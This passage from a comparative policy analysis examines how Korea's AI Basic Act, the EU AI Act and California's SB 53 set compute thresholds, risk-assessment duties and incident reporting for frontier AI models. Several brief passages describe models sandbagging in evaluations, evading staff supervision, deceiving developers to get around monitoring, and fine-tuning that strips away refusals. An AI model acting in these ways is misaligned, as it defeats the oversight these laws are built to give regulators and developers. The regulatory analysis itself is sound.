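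The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. An annex to the Act lists what the Commission should consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, benchmark results and the number of business users in the EU. A developer must wait at least six months after designation before asking for a reassessment.

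An EU developer whose model is above the threshold has the duties unless it convinces the Commission that the model should not count. A Korean developer can also contest coverage, but it has the duties only if its model meets all three conditions, so MSIT would need grounds for saying that the technology was advanced enough and the potential impact broad enough. Because all three conditions must be met, Korea also cannot extend Article 32 to a dangerous model below 10^26. Schwab and colleagues credited both the EU and Korea with a power to designate models, but any such power in Korea would be subject to this limit.

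SB 53 has the simplest test. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its developer must publish certain information when releasing the model and report critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer, which together with its affiliates has annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have the first two duties but would not have to publish a framework.

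California's revenue tier replaced the cost test in the vetoed SB 1047. Neither Korea nor the EU considers a company's revenue when deciding whether it has frontier safety duties. Only California adjusts the duties to reflect that poorer companies can less easily afford the paperwork, though a poor company with a powerful model can do as much harm as a rich one.

| | Korea | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
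| Compute threshold | 10^26 or more | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 |
| Further conditions | Most advanced technology; risk of broad and serious impact | None, but the developer can rebut the presumption | None for the basic duties; revenue above $500 million for the others |
| Models below the threshold | Outside Article 32 | The Commission can designate them | Outside SB 53 |

The EU threshold covers more models every year. Frontier training compute doubles about every six months, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and Korean thresholds represents about 20 months of growth at the frontier. Ansari reports that Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service, recommended raising the EU figure to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically.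 If the Commission raised it, all three laws would use the same number, but they might still cover different models, partly because they count operations differently.

### What counts towards the total

The Korean guidelines let developers either estimate training compute or read it from hardware logs. Bae, Kim & Lee add that the September 2025 drafts covered when to calculate compute and which components to include.

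The method used to count operations can determine whether a model qualifies. Suppose a developer trains on 20,000 chips for 150 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, and according to the logs, the chips averaged 40 per cent of this. The total is 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 12.96 million seconds, or about 1.04 × 10^26 operations. If the true average was 38 per cent, the total falls to 9.85 × 10^25 and the model is below the Korean threshold. The estimating formula based on parameters and tokens could give a different total again, because developers often make chips repeat some calculations to save memory. A total based on the logs would include these repeats, but one based on the formula would not.

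Korea's Draft Notice, as quoted by BSA, counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". Pre-processing means cleaning and selecting data before training, and fine-tuning means further training on a smaller, specially chosen set of data. A developer may leave out computation that made "no substantial contribution" to improving the AI's capabilities, but BSA complains that the notice does not define that phrase.

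A failed training run shows why a definition would help. A developer that used 1.04 × 10^26 operations in total might have spent 6 × 10^24 of them on a run that it abandoned because of a software fault. Excluding that run would reduce the total to 9.8 × 10^25, which is below 10^26. The exclusion seems reasonable if the finished model gained nothing from the run, but if the developer learned from the failure and chose better settings for the next attempt, it is unclear whether the computation contributed. A developer close to the threshold has an incentive to say that it did not.

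The EU Act's preamble counts all computation intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training (the first and largest stage), fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). The European Commission's *Usmernenia Komisie o rozsahu povinností poskytovateľov modelov AI na všeobecné účely* (2025), the Slovak text of its guidelines for providers of general-purpose models, allows a 30 per cent margin of error in a developer's estimate. A developer could therefore report 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith for a model that used 1.17 × 10^25.

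SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward for good results) or other material modification, but it does not mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^25 operations to have an older model write practice problems and then 9 × 10^25 to train a new model on them. The European total is 1.1 × 10^26, while the Californian total might be only 9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The Korean total would depend on whether MSIT treats writing new data as pre-processing.

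Under each definition, authorities depend on developers for the compute figures. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States, under its former executive order, had an independent technical way to check reported compute or to tell whether a developer had disclosed all its training runs. The hardware logs mentioned in the Korean guidelines would give MSIT something to inspect, but the developer or its cloud provider would still hold them.

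### When another company modifies the model

Fine-tuning rarely takes much compute. Pistillo and Villalobos examined three families of fine-tuned models, and in each, fine-tuning used less than 10 per cent of the original training compute. They argue that larger amounts create a loophole, because a developer could fine-tune a model from just below a threshold into a more capable one that would have crossed the threshold if trained from scratch. They estimate that fine-tuning starts to measurably improve a model's general performance, by about 2 per cent, when it uses around 14 per cent of the original compute. They therefore advised the United States to count fine-tuning towards the threshold once it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute.

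None of the three laws uses that figure. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation and do not bind the courts. Korea's Draft Notice relies on the undefined idea of a substantial modification.

If one company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and a second company fine-tunes it with another 2.5 × 10^25, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

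In Korea, the base developer's compute is below the threshold, so it has no Article 32 duties. The second company's compute takes the total above the threshold. If MSIT considers the modification substantial, and the modified model also meets the conditions on technology and impact, the second company has the full set of duties. It could avoid these duties by showing that a little over 5 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of its own compute, made no substantial contribution.

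In the EU, the base developer has the systemic-risk duties because it used well over 10^25 operations to train its model. The threshold for the second company to become a provider is a third of the original compute, or about 2.67 × 10^25 operations. It used 31 per cent, about 1.7 × 10^24 operations below the threshold, so it does not become a provider.

Under SB 53, the base model is not a frontier model, but the modified one is, because compute from the original run and the fine-tuning is added together. However, the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute on the model to pass the threshold, and the second company used only a quarter of the threshold amount. A court might also count the base model's compute toward the second company's total, but on the more natural reading neither company is a frontier developer.

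| Company | Korea, under the Draft Notice | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer (8 × 10^25) | No Article 32 duties | Systemic-risk duties | No SB 53 duties |
| Modifier (2.5 × 10^25) | All Article 32 duties, if the modification is substantial and the other conditions hold | No provider duties | Probably no SB 53 duties |

If one company had done all the work, it would have passed the threshold in all three places. When the work is split between companies, an equally capable model can be the responsibility of the modifier in Korea, the base developer in the EU and probably nobody in California.

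BSA objects to the Korean result. Article 32 requires a company to manage risk over the AI's whole life cycle, including its original training. Fine-tuning someone else's model does not give a company access to the original training data, the test results or the list of known weaknesses. The company would have to document a model it knows less about than the original developer, which would have no duties. BSA proposes limiting the modifier's duties to the risks its own changes create.

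The complaint about access is fair, but BSA's proposed limit would leave a gap. A base model might be capable of giving dangerous information about viruses but trained to refuse, and fine-tuning might weaken the refusals. The danger comes from the combination, and under BSA's proposal each company could attribute it to the other. The modifier can test the finished model for such behaviour without seeing the original data, so MSIT could require that test and excuse the modifier from explaining training decisions it had no part in.

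### Has any model met the Korean conditions?

The Korea Herald reported the government's view that no model met the conditions, but did not give a reason for it. Published estimates suggest that at least one model meets the compute condition. Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations, more than four times the Korean threshold.

This is an outside estimate, but it is plausible. In 2024 xAI announced a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in 29 days.

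The two other conditions could in principle explain the government's view. Grok 3 was almost a year old by January 2026, so officials may have thought it was no longer among the most advanced models. But some model is always the most advanced, so this reasoning could exclude every model only if all those that used at least 10^26 operations had fallen behind newer models that used fewer.

Officials might instead have doubted that any model posed a broad and serious risk. If so, they were more confident than some developers. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. The condition also refers to a risk of harm, so a model could meet it without having hurt anyone.

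An earlier ministry briefing, in September 2025, suggests a simpler explanation, that officials believed no developer had yet reached 10^26. Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, a report on the briefing, gives the 10^26 threshold without mentioning the other conditions. It then says that no domestic or foreign model met "this standard", though the government expected such models soon. That matched public data at the end of 2024, when Pistillo and Villalobos found no known model above 10^26, but Grok 3 appeared two months later. The ministry may have used old figures or accepted only totals that developers had confirmed.

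The statement was correct by a wide margin for Korean models. SK Telecom's A.X K1 is one of the large models developed under the government's programme to build "sovereign" Korean AI. According to the company's technical documentation, it has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for any one token, and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. The usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per training token gives 6 × (3.3 × 10^10) × 10^13, or about 2 × 10^24, operations. That is 2 per cent of the Korean threshold of 10^26 and a fifth of the EU's. Even if SK Telecom doubled its training compute every six months, it would need nearly three years to reach the Korean threshold.

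Critics think the ministry intended the category to be this small. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary from an association of privacy professionals, argues that the government drastically narrowed the law to cover as few companies as possible, partly through the 10^26 threshold. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S. Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the planned regulation "virtually non-existent", while industry representatives said it would damage competitiveness.

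The January statement was an opinion given at a briefing and does not exempt a model that meets the conditions, though it may have led developers to think they could wait. By July 2026, Schwab and colleagues were treating the United States and China as having developers above 10^26. In a filing the following month, BSA asked MSIT to postpone and narrow the Draft Notice, which suggests that its members take the possibility of being covered seriously. In mid-November 2026, 김 (2026) restated the three conditions in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a ZDNet Korea article on the international spread of frontier rules, but did not name any model that met them.

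### Models or systems

The EU's systemic-risk duties and SB 53 both apply to models, meaning trained sets of parameters. ITIF reads Article 32 of South Korea's Act as applying to AI systems, and 김's account of the conditions also refers to a system. A system is a product, such as a translation app or a customer service chatbot, that combines one or more models with other software. The Act defines AI systems by their ability to infer outputs such as predictions and recommendations.

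BSA wants MSIT to confirm that the duties apply to models rather than systems. It points out that one language model may be part of hundreds of systems, and that training compute is a property of the model. If the duties applied to systems, a developer might have to assess the same model again for every product. Compute would also be harder to count. For example, a video assistant might combine a language model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations and a video model trained with 4 × 10^25. Neither model reaches 10^26, but the assistant would if MSIT added the two figures together.

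Looking at systems still has some merit, because a model is more dangerous when it is connected to tools that let it run programs or send money than when it can only answer questions. Korea's broad-impact condition is difficult to apply without knowing what the model will be able to do in use. The EU's approach partly addresses this because developers can evaluate a model in the kinds of systems where they expect people to use it.

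The Draft Notice makes the question less urgent because it limits the duties to developers and substantial modifiers. Most companies that build a product on someone else's model would be outside Article 32 on either reading. The wording matters more for developers, who need to know whether to submit one assessment or many.

### Whether compute should be the trigger

ITIF thinks Korea should remove the compute threshold. It argues that compute measures the resources used to train a model but is a poor guide to the model's effects once people use it. Different kinds of AI also need very different amounts of compute, so a threshold suited to language models might miss a powerful vision model, while a lower one would cover many harmless systems. Small adjustments after training can change a model's impact with little extra compute. Faster chips and more efficient algorithms also soon make any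 threshold outdated.

The argument about efficiency combines two opposite effects. Faster chips make operations cheaper without changing how many a given training method needs, so more developers can afford to pass the threshold and the law covers more models. Better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed for a given level of capability, so a dangerous model can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold would offset the effect of faster chips but make it easier for dangerous models to stay below it.

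Instead of the threshold, ITIF would have Korea's AI safety institute test systems after release in important sectors, track failures and publish what it finds. These tests can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss, because a model may behave differently with real patients or borrowers. But they begin only once people are using the system. The authorities need the developer to find out before release whether a model could help someone design a weapon or whether a thief could copy its parameters.

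Defenders of thresholds, including Pistillo and Villalobos, answer that compute is only a first filter. Korea's threshold fits this description, since a harmless model above 10^26 FLOP would not meet the law's impact condition. ITIF's concern about covering harmless systems therefore applies less to the Korean law than to one that relied on compute alone.

A compute threshold is much harder to defend for the models it exempts. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations could be more dangerous than a general chatbot a hundred times larger, yet neither Article 32 nor SB 53 would require any developer to examine it. The EU can designate such a model if it is general-purpose and someone brings it to the Commission's attention. Korea could keep its threshold as a trigger for testing before release, and add a power of designation and ITIF's tests after release. According to BSA,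 the working group reviewing the Act is expected to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion.

### How much the coverage overlaps

The shared threshold somewhat supports the convergence view, because a rich company that trains its own model well above 10^26 has duties in the EU and California and meets the compute condition in Korea. The laws agree less in other cases, since only the EU covers models between 10^25 and 10^26, and each law treats companies that modify someone else's model differently. These differences seem to result more from separate drafting than from conflicting national interests, though a threshold far above Korean developers' own models also suits Korea's industry.

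Korea's definition is much like those of the EU and California, but its government began by declaring that no model met it. On coverage, the evidence therefore best fits the view that governments have adopted similar frontier rules but don't apply them with equal force. That conclusion would need revising if MSIT acknowledged that a particular model met all three conditions, or if a developer submitted the results that Article 32 requires.

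## What each law requires developers to do about risk

Once a model meets all three Korean conditions, Article 32 requires its developer to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI's life cycle, set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to MSIT. The Act leaves the methods to a ministerial notice (BSA, 2026), which was still a draft in August 2026.

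Until MSIT issues the notice, developers have to rely on guidelines for the details. MSIT collected comments on the September 2025 drafts for about four months, and Chambers' *Recent regulatory trends in AI industry* reports that these led to the most changes in the transparency guidelines. MSIT released the final safety guidelines on 22 January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes them as a reference instrument that MSIT may revise as the law, the technology or the risks change. A developer may therefore use its own method, but it still has to carry out the three tasks and would have to convince MSIT that the method was good enough.

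### Article 32 step by step

Under the guidelines, the developer should first list what could go wrong. Eichen reports that the list should cover systemic risks, errors, bias, security weaknesses and possible misuse, and should draw on research, past incidents and red-team testing. The developer should document its assessments and update them every quarter.

The developer then rates each risk by its severity, materiality, likelihood, frequency and manageability. People from several disciplines should do this work, independently of the development, business and marketing teams. A product manager with a launch date to meet, for example, has a motive to rate a risk as unlikely.

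The third part is mitigation. The developer ranks the risks, chooses a measure for each and gets the plan approved, with stricter approval requirements for higher risks. Afterwards it repeats the assessment to check whether the measures worked.

Suppose a red team gets a model to explain how to disable the safety controls at a water treatment plant. The independent group might rate the severity as very high but the likelihood as low, because an attacker would also need access to the plant. Given the severity, the developer might require its board to approve the plan. The developer then trains the model to refuse such requests, and the group repeats the tests. If the model still answers one attempt in fifty, the developer has to record this and decide what to do. According to Eichen, the guidelines do not specify a failure rate at which the developer must hold back the release.

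The second task is to set up an incident system. Under the guidelines, the developer should have written criteria for what counts as a safety incident and monitor continuously for incidents and early warning signs. A dedicated team, independent of the company's business interests and able to call on outside experts, should handle the response. The developer also needs procedures for each stage, from noticing an incident to reviewing it afterwards, and should train everyone who works on the system at any point in its life cycle.

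Finally, the developer submits documentation of the risk programme and the incident system to MSIT. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) notes that the draft guidelines explained what evidence to attach. According to Eichen, the developer must file within three months of determining that its AI meets the conditions. It must file again within one month if a modification increases the risk or new risks come to light.

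This timetable lets a developer release a model before MSIT has received any documents about it. If a developer determined on 1 March that its model met the conditions and released it on 15 March, the documents would be due on 1 June, 78 days after the release. Article 32 covers the whole life cycle, so the developer should have assessed the model before releasing it, but MSIT could not check this until the public was already using the model. The three months also run from the developer's own determination, so a developer that is slow to decide whether Article 32 applies gets more time.

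### How the notice changed between drafts

MSIT redefined "risk" between September 2025 and August 2026. According to Bae, Kim & Lee's summary, the first draft defined risk as the possibility that using an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and counted only technically foreseeable cases. The 2026 Draft Notice, as quoted by BSA, defines it as the likelihood of harm to a person's life, body or fundamental rights, combined with the severity of that harm.

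The new definition is closer to what risk assessors normally mean by the word. It is also not limited to foreseeable cases, although the January 2026 guidelines still refer to "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A developer surprised by its model's behaviour could have argued under the 2025 draft that the danger fell outside the definition, but under the 2026 draft it would have to base that argument on the guidelines, which do not bind MSIT.

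Public safety has moved from the definition of risk to the definition of an incident. As a result, if a model could disable a payment network without injuring anyone, its developer might not have to assess that danger in advance but would have to report the outage if it happened. This gap is probably narrow. BSA notes that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include property, privacy, equality and free expression, and almost all serious threats to public safety affect at least one of these.

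MSIT has also moved some material from the guidelines into the notice, which will bind developers once it is final. The January guidelines recommended reporting incidents in three stages, and the 2026 Draft Notice would make this compulsory. The 2025 draft notice instead required a report seven days after a serious incident, according to Baker Botts. The 2025 package left the explanation of which computation counts towards the threshold to the guidelines, but the 2026 Draft Notice includes its own rule. A developer that treated the January guidelines as optional would therefore have more to do when the notice takes effect.

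The Draft Notice does not include other parts of the guidelines, and BSA complains that it does not explain how the two documents fit together. The guidelines give integrating the model with a high-impact AI system as an example of a substantial modification. Under that example, a hospital that built a frontier model into its system for choosing treatments might have to assess the model's risks. The hospital cannot tell whether the example will still apply, because the Draft Notice does not define "substantial modification".

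It is also unclear whether developers will have to file every year. The 2025 draft notice required annual submissions after the first one. In his account of the final guidelines, Eichen mentions only the first filing and the updates, and BSA does not discuss the filing timetable in its comments on the 2026 draft.

### Article 55 and the European Code

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track and report serious incidents, and adequately protect the models and the hardware they run on against cyberattack.

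Developers can fulfil these duties by following the Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework, a document that explains how it will assess and control systemic risks in all its covered models. The Code names four risks that every signatory has to analyse:

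- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- help with cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale.

The signatory also has to look for other systemic risks specific to its model. For each of the four named risks, it defines measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be beyond the current model's abilities. For biological weapons, a signatory might put a model in the first tier if it can only repeat textbook material, in the second if it can help a trained biologist fix a failed experiment, and in the third if it can guide a novice through the whole process. In its framework, the signatory explains which safeguards it will need at each tier.

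The developer then tests which tier the model has reached. A weak test can make a capable model look harmless, so the Code requires testers to try as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out dangerous abilities. They must also consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. Independent external evaluators must test the model too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the developer searched early enough and found no one qualified.

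A signatory may proceed only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. It explains its judgement in a model report, which also contains the test results and describes the safeguards. The AI Office normally receives this report by the time the model goes on sale in the EU. The signatory must update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

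Each company still sets its own risk tiers, as under the Seoul commitments. The Code adds to Article 55 by requiring companies to define these tiers before deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to explain their reasoning to the AI Office.

### California's published frameworks

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer has to follow the frontier AI framework it publishes. The framework must explain, among other things:

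- which thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- how it reduces those risks and reviews them before release;
- how it uses outside assessors;
- how it protects the parameters of unreleased models from theft.

The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change.

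Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, no later than the day of release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

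SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their models. A model that writes code for its own developer could evade the staff who supervise it, possibly months before any release. The framework must therefore explain how the developer manages such risks. The developer must also send summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets.

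No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not misstate how well they are following their frameworks. The ban does not apply to reasonable statements made in good faith. Much of a framework's legal force comes from this ban. A developer that promises to test whether every model can help with weapons, then releases one untested, has broken its framework, and if it also claims to have done the test, it has made a false statement.

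SB 53 requires a developer to set and describe thresholds, but does not limit how dangerous a model may be. A company can therefore reduce its exposure by promising little. If it sets a very high threshold, discloses it and keeps to it, it has complied with this part of the law.

The table compares the duties and shows where a Korean or EU duty comes from guidelines or the Code rather than from the law itself.

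| Duty | Korea | EU | California | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written approach to risk | Identify, assess and mitigate risks over the life cycle; written programme (guidelines) | Safety and security framework (Code) | Frontier AI framework, for large frontier developers | MSIT; the AI Office, with public summaries where needed; the Californian public |
| Testing the model | Red-team testing as one source of evidence (guidelines) | Evaluation and adversarial testing (Article 55) | The tests that the developer's framework describes | MSIT; the AI Office; the public, in summary |
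| Independent assessment | Assessors independent of development, business and marketing (guidelines) | External evaluators, with exceptions (Code) | Developer describes its use of outside assessors | MSIT; the AI Office; the public, in summary |
| Decision to release | Stricter approval for higher risks (guidelines) | Proceed only if the risk is acceptable (Code) | Review that the framework describes | MSIT; the AI Office; the public, in outline |
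| Protecting the model | Identify security weaknesses (guidelines) | Adequate cybersecurity (Article 55) | Framework describes security practices | MSIT; the AI Office; the public, with redactions |
| Report on each model | Within three months of the developer's determination (guidelines) | Normally by release (Code) | By release | MSIT; the AI Office; the public |
| Risks from internal use | Doubtful if the developer never provides the model to others | Part of assessing development and use | Regular summaries of assessments, for large frontier developers | MSIT, if covered; the AI Office; the Office of Emergency Services |

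### Does Korea require tests for dangerous capabilities?

Article 32 requires developers to assess risk but does not name any capability they must test for. The guidelines mention red-teaming, which could fill this gap, but the term covers two different exercises. In one, testers try to get past the finished product's safeguards. In the other, usually called a capability evaluation, they measure how much harm the model could help someone do without those safeguards. Developers need the second kind because a thief who copies the model's parameters can remove the safeguards by further training.

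MSIT has issued separate guidance on running AI red teams. MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming practices* (2026) reports that the ministry published it in July 2026 alongside guidance on security threats, and linked the growing importance of red-teaming to finding security vulnerabilities. Testing for such vulnerabilities would help a developer discover that users can trick its model, but not necessarily whether the underlying model can design a toxin.

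A developer that wants to do as little as possible might read that large models may help people produce toxins, rate the risk as severe but unlikely, train its model to refuse such requests and confirm that the model usually does. It might never measure how much useful help the model could give without the refusals. In the EU, the Commission could cite the developer's failure to evaluate the model as Article 55 requires. In California, the state would have to show that the developer had broken its published framework, made a false statement or left out something the framework must contain.

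In Korea, MSIT would have to argue that this was not a real assessment. It would have a reasonable case, because the 2026 definition of risk includes both likelihood and severity, and a developer that has not tested the capability has little basis for calling the danger unlikely. But the developer could reply that it had followed the guidelines by consulting research and running a red team. A conscientious developer would evaluate dangerous capabilities as part of the process Korea requires, but no text in force clearly compels a reluctant one to do so. MSIT could settle the matter by adding a short list of capabilities to the notice and requiring developers to test for them with the safeguards removed.

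Ten National Assembly members led by Kim Seong-won introduced a bill on 3 August 2026 that would go further, letting the state designate and manage AI models likely to pose a serious danger to national security or public safety (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). They argued that current law contained only general provisions on high-impact AI and lacked an adequate safety regime for high-risk models. This overlooks Article 32, although that article does not specify which dangers the government should look for.

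The Korean duty is broader than the others in that the guidelines include errors and bias among the risks developers should look for. These fall outside California's definition of catastrophic risk and the four risks named in the European Code. For example, if a model often misread Korean medical abbreviations, that error would belong in a Korean risk assessment even if the model could not help anyone build a weapon.

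BSA thinks this breadth could lead developers to list fewer risks, because the Draft Notice defines a safety incident partly as a risk that has materialised, and developers may want to avoid having to report listed risks later. This incentive is real but weaker than BSA suggests. The definition of risk does not depend on the developer's list, so a harm that someone suffers can be reportable whether or not the developer predicted it. Leaving a risk off the list would mainly make the developer slower to notice the resulting harm.

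### Whether a private filing can replace publication

A filing to MSIT can contain more information than a framework published in California. The developer must attach evidence, and it has less reason to remove sensitive details from a document that only officials will read. California's Attorney General starts with summaries written for publication. The Korean arrangement could work better if the only goal were to inform one competent authority.

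For developers' filings to be useful, however, someone at MSIT would need to notice when a test was too easy or a developer had chosen a comparison that favored its model. The Act provides for an AI Safety Institute, whose researchers could make these checks, but Article 32 does not require anyone to review a filing within a set time or approve a model before release.

Published frameworks let more people check how a developer manages risk. A university biologist can read that a company tests its models with multiple-choice questions and object that such questions are a poor measure of laboratory skill. Journalists can compare a company's promises with what it did, and employees can see when their employer has broken a public promise. Article 32 does not require the developer or MSIT to publish the filing, so outsiders in Korea have no equivalent document to check. A developer could also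 weaken its risk policy from one filing to the next without the public knowing, whereas in California it would have to publish the change and explain it.

Publishing a detailed account of a model's safeguards helps people who want to get around them. Companies may also prefer vague language because they know the state and the press will hold them to whatever they write. The best arrangement is probably to give a regulator the full report and publish a shorter version.

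Korea's disclosure rules are closer to the EU's than to California's, because developers in both Korea and the EU report mainly to officials. In the EU, signatories send the AI Office their full framework and model reports. They publish summaries only where outsiders need them to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may leave out commercially sensitive details.

Korea does require publication in another part of the same Act. Operators of high-impact AI must implement safety measures and post them, according to Shin & Kim. Eichen adds that the website must name the person responsible for the system, and Baker Botts notes that operators may remove trade secrets. A company that uses a modest model to screen job applicants therefore has to tell the public how it manages risk, while the developer of the most powerful model in the country does not. Commercial secrecy cannot fully explain the difference,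 because MSIT could let developers of high-performance AI remove trade secrets too.

The omission may have little effect for now, because American developers covered by Article 32 will usually have published a framework for California, which Koreans can also read. It would matter if a developer sold its model in Korea but did no business in California. The Korean filing might then be the only safety document that any law required from the developer, and the Korean public would not see it.

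### What Korea adds for a developer with a European framework

An American developer that has signed the European Code and trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations already has a safety framework, results from its own tests and from external evaluators, and a model report for the AI Office. If the model also meets Korea's two other conditions, the developer can reuse most of this material there. Korean officials intended some overlap. Baker Botts reports that the 2025 drafts linked their duties to the EU AI Act, to a risk management framework from the US standards agency NIST and to Korean industry standards. Bae, Kim & Lee say the guidelines refer to EU and US standards to help align the rules.

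The developer would first have to decide whether Article 32 applied and record the date of that decision, which starts the three-month period. It would then have to widen its list of risks. The Code asks signatories to consider fundamental rights only where the risk is systemic, so the European file might not cover ordinary errors or bias in the model's Korean answers.

The developer would also have reason to repeat some tests in Korean, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English or French may still answer it in Korean. Article 55 concerns systemic risks at EU level, so a developer could reasonably test mainly in European languages. Neither the Draft Notice's definition of risk nor the guidelines, as Eichen describes them, mention tests in Korean, but an assessment of the risk to people in Korea would be weak without such tests.

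The developer might also need to reorganise its safety testing, because testers who report to the head of model development may not be independent enough for the Korean guidelines, even if outside evaluators have checked their results. The quarterly update would mean four assessments a year, whereas the Code requires at least two model reports for the most capable models. The developer's incident team would also need a way to report to MSIT, which expects a first report within 24 hours under the Draft Notice.

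Most of the remaining work is translating and rearranging documents. For high-impact AI, the guidelines let companies reuse comparable assessments of the effects on fundamental rights, including those prepared under the EU Act. Eichen reports that MSIT is working out how to recognise specific frameworks, but he describes no such arrangement for Article 32. BSA has asked MSIT to let developers meet some of the follow-up duties after an incident through their existing response procedures. MSIT could go further and accept the European model report as the main part of the Korean filing, with a supplement on Korean users, but sending the full report to a second government would create another place from which someone could steal it.

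A Korean developer going the other way would have much more work to do. If it had done everything in the Korean guidelines and then wanted to sell its model in Europe as a signatory of the Code, it would have to define capability tiers, test with the safeguards removed, bring in external evaluators and show why the remaining risk was acceptable. To prepare for such cases, 최, 송 and colleagues at Korea's AI Safety Institute translated and organised the Code and related material for Korean readers in *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델 실천강령 안내서*. They present it as a research reference that may contain their own views, not as an official position.

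This imbalance counts against the strongest version of the convergence view, that the same safety work would satisfy all three laws. A developer that meets the European standard has met most of the Korean requirements, but following only the Korean guidelines leaves it far short of the European ones. The divergence view does not fit well either, because Korean officials borrowed openly from European and American standards and added little that reflects a distinctly Korean idea of AI safety.

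The evidence best supports the view that the three laws impose similar kinds of duties but differ in how strongly they bind developers. Korea and California both leave much of the standard to developers. California partly compensates by making each developer's choices public, and the EU does so by requiring tests and giving a specialised regulator the results. Korea has a regulator to receive results, but as of August 2026 it had not settled what they must contain.

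## How quickly incidents must be reported, and what counts as one

MSIT's Draft Notice is more exact about incidents than about risk assessment. As BSA sets out its terms, a developer would have to report to the ministry three times:

- within 24 hours of becoming aware of an incident, to say that it has happened;
- within 7 days of that first report, to describe the initial response;
- within 15 days of the first report, to give the results.

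The last report must explain the cause, the scale of the harm, how the developer removed any remaining risk and how it will prevent a repeat. A developer that became aware of an incident on 1 March would have until 2 March to file the first report. If it filed that day, the other two would be due on 9 and 17 March.

### Three definitions of an incident

The Draft Notice defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of an infringement of someone's life, body or fundamental rights. An "AI-related safety incident" occurs when an AI malfunction or "a similar cause" makes such a risk a reality or seriously harms public safety.

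The word "serious" applies only to public safety, so under a literal reading even a small infringement of a fundamental right is an incident. If an AI medical assistant showed one patient another patient's test results, it would infringe the second patient's privacy, and the developer would have 24 hours to tell MSIT.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that legislators wrote this definition for AI systems and did not adapt it when they added the rules on models. "Property", for example, appears to mean physical objects, so a model that broke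 into a company's servers and copied its data might not have caused a serious incident.

The European Commission has tried to fill this gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. The Code of Practice has similar wording, but neither text binds the courts.

California's SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a frontier model's parameters, changes them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury;
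- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Some accounts of the first category, including BSA's and *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), also include property damage. They cite or follow the wording of section 1107, which is part of SB 53's whistleblower protections. The reporting duty has a separate definition, which does not mention property as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026). A thief could therefore copy and sell a model's parameters, at great cost to the developer, without creating a duty to report.

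### What the definitions miss

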